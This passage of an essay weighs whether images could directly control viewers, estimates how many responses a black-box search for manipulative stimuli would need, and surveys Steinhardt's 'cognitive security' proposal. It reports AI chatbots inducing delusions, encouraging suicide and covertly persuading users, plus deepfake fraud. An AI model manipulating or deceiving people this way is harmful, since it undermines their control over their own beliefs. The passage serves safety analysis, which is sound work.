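A reader with a background in computer security put the same question in terms of computing, where engineers try to keep the data a program works on separate from the instructions that control the program. He argued that advertising reaches people as data, which they process for their own purposes, while Ngo's patterns act directly as instructions. He asked for a real example of the second kind and could suggest only a very low sound, around 19 vibrations a second, that reportedly causes dread. A photosensitive seizure is a better candidate because it doesn't depend on how the viewer interprets the picture. But the seizure interrupts the brain's activity without giving the brain any instructions.

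### Obedience, duration and spread

Believers in the strong claim pointed to hypnosis and cults as weaker versions of what the story describes. The sceptic answered that a hypnotised person has to understand a suggestion to follow it, so the influence travels through language, which exists so that people can affect one another. He added that the person has chosen to be less critical for a while. He thought hypnosis shows that people can be willing to obey in a particular setting, as Orne's students were with the snake and the acid, rather than that there is a hidden route to their behaviour.

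Unlike a picture, a cult leader can watch how recruits react, reward them and control most of what they see and hear for months. Believers in disabling images replied that a sufficiently skilled attacker could do more by these means than any human has, and that people who can recognise an influence as meaningful are not immune to it. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about a disabling picture to one about a long and very persuasive relationship.

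The sceptic next argued that brains drift back to their normal state. Hypnosis ends by itself, and an attacker who wanted a lasting effect would have to install something that keeps itself going, which requires much more precision than a brief disturbance. Looking at stripes can alter vision for months, as in the McCollough effect, but the only lasting change is a faint tint on other stripes. Ngo suggested that the sky could get round this by first making anyone it captured keep looking at it, so that it could reprogram them in more detail. He admitted that this made the clumsy glitchers in his story unrealistically incompetent. His suggestion assumes that the first exposure produces obedience, which is the step in dispute.

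Spreading the attack from person to person is harder still. Glitchers infect others by waving their hands, so each victim must reproduce a stimulus that needed great precision to create. The believer cited an estimate that people's deliberate output is only about 10 bits a second. Suppose the attack needs just 1% of the information that the eyes take in during one minute, or 4.8 million bits. At 10 bits a second, a victim would have to gesture continuously for five and a half days to pass it on. This figure is rough because gestures contain more detail than people deliberately choose, but the believer also thought that hand movements alone would probably not be enough. A real victim could forward the video instead, and would need only an ordinary reason to share it.

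### How many looks a search would take

Readers also disagreed about how the machines in "Trojan Sky" would have developed their patterns. One assumed that they tried variations with little feedback, which would explain why the results were so poor. Ngo had imagined that they could simulate people and experiment on the simulations. Nobody can simulate a person that way today, so an attacker without a good model would have to test candidate patterns on real viewers.

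A volunteer who responds to a new picture every two seconds gives 1,800 responses an hour. Ilyas and colleagues studied attacks that can see only a classifier's answers, not its workings. They reported in 2018 that forcing a standard photograph classifier to give a chosen wrong label typically took about 11,500 queries if the classifier returned its full list of probabilities, and about 2.7 million if it returned only a label. If any wrong label will do, a later method called Square Attack needs about 200 queries or fewer on average against ordinary networks.

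People are harder to query than classifiers because they get tired, learn and give different answers to the same question. To tell whether a picture shifts choices from 50% to 52%, an attacker needs about 2,500 responses, which reduces random variation to about one percentage point. If each of 11,500 queries required that many, the attack would take about 29 million responses.

The table compares one volunteer with a feed that has a million viewers, each watching 100 short clips a day. Such a feed produces 100 million responses a day, or about 1,160 a second.

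| Type of search | Responses needed | One volunteer | Feed with a million viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 200 | 7 minutes | Under a second |
| Chosen answer, with probabilities | 11,500 | 6.4 hours | 10 seconds |
| Chosen answer, label only | 2.7 million | 1,500 hours | 39 minutes |
| Chosen answer, each step measured to 2 points | 29 million | 16,000 hours | 7 hours |

Only the easiest searches are practical for one person, and 16,000 hours is more than five years of eight-hour days with no days off. The number of responses is not an obstacle for a large feed.

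But a feed combines responses from different people, so it finds what works on the average viewer and misses weaknesses specific to one person. It records watching, tapping and buying, and can search only for content that changes those behaviors. The MIT model predicted that no single alteration would work on every photograph, so success with one clip might not carry over to the next.

A search also needs partial successes to guide it. If slightly altered versions of a disabling picture did nothing, the software would get no signal that it was close. If they did have an effect, people would fall ill during the search. About 250 of a million viewers would be photosensitive at the usual rate of 1 in 4,000, and hospitals and newspapers would probably notice their seizures, as they did in Japan. A search for clips that people watch slightly longer would not be noticed this way, and any platform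 that tunes its recommendations to viewing time is already running one.

An attacker with a good model of how viewers respond also needs to test fewer images on them. The MIT researchers needed only about 20,000 presentations, which took one day, to build the model they used to steer the activity of a monkey's brain cells. A company could likewise train a model on its users' past behaviour, use it to search for effective images without showing users anything, and test only the best candidates on real people.

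### Protecting judgement as a safety field

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wants AI safety researchers to work on threats that do not depend on a disabling image. His *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* (May 2026) defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. He writes that people could lose that control if AI becomes very good at persuading them of arbitrary positions, if conversations with it lead them to lose touch with reality, or if it becomes effective at blackmail or at producing convincing falsehoods.

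His examples have already happened. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and children have killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them. At the engineering firm Arup, scammers used live fake video of the finance chief and other colleagues to persuade an employee to transfer $25.6 million in 15 payments. The employee's senses worked normally, and his reasoning was sound given what he believed he was seeing. The fraud worked because video had until recently been good evidence of who was on a call.

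Steinhardt accepts that many of the current victims were already vulnerable, but expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone. Governments, advertisers and developers all have reasons to exploit such weaknesses. He calls for independent testing of AI systems, openness about what developers reward during training, and clearer liability for harm. He also sees an unusual political opportunity, because child-safety campaigners in the United States already care about the problem and were the main group that blocked a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

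The Cognitive Security Task Force, a group at Stanford University, uses similar language in *Rethinking Cognitive Security*. Its members considered terms such as "cognitive liberty" and "mental privacy", but chose "security" because they thought it best described a world in which people can build these technologies with malicious intent.

Critics of Steinhardt's proposal questioned its definition. One argued that people never fully control their beliefs, since parents, friends and advertisements all shape those beliefs. He preferred a standard of awareness and consent, under which people should know when somebody has designed material to change their minds. That standard would rule out the covert chatbot that argued about basic income and permit the open one, although the open one changed far more minds.

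Steinhardt wants software that simulates how people respond to AI, so that testers can examine many systems cheaply. But a good simulation would also help anyone trying to influence people. One reply in the discussion was that a large company would learn little from simulations of short-term reactions that it could not learn from its own users, while the simulations would help outside testers, who have no users to study. The estimate for a feed with a million viewers supports this, since such a company can collect millions of responses within hours. The reply is less reassuring about a small group of attackers, who also have no users to study.

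Simulations would not reveal effects that build up over months, so Steinhardt's supporters want to study those in real people. Economists have done this for social media by paying randomly chosen users to leave Facebook and measuring how their well-being changed. One participant thought a similar study of chatbots should start soon, because in a few years it may be hard to find people willing to live without them.
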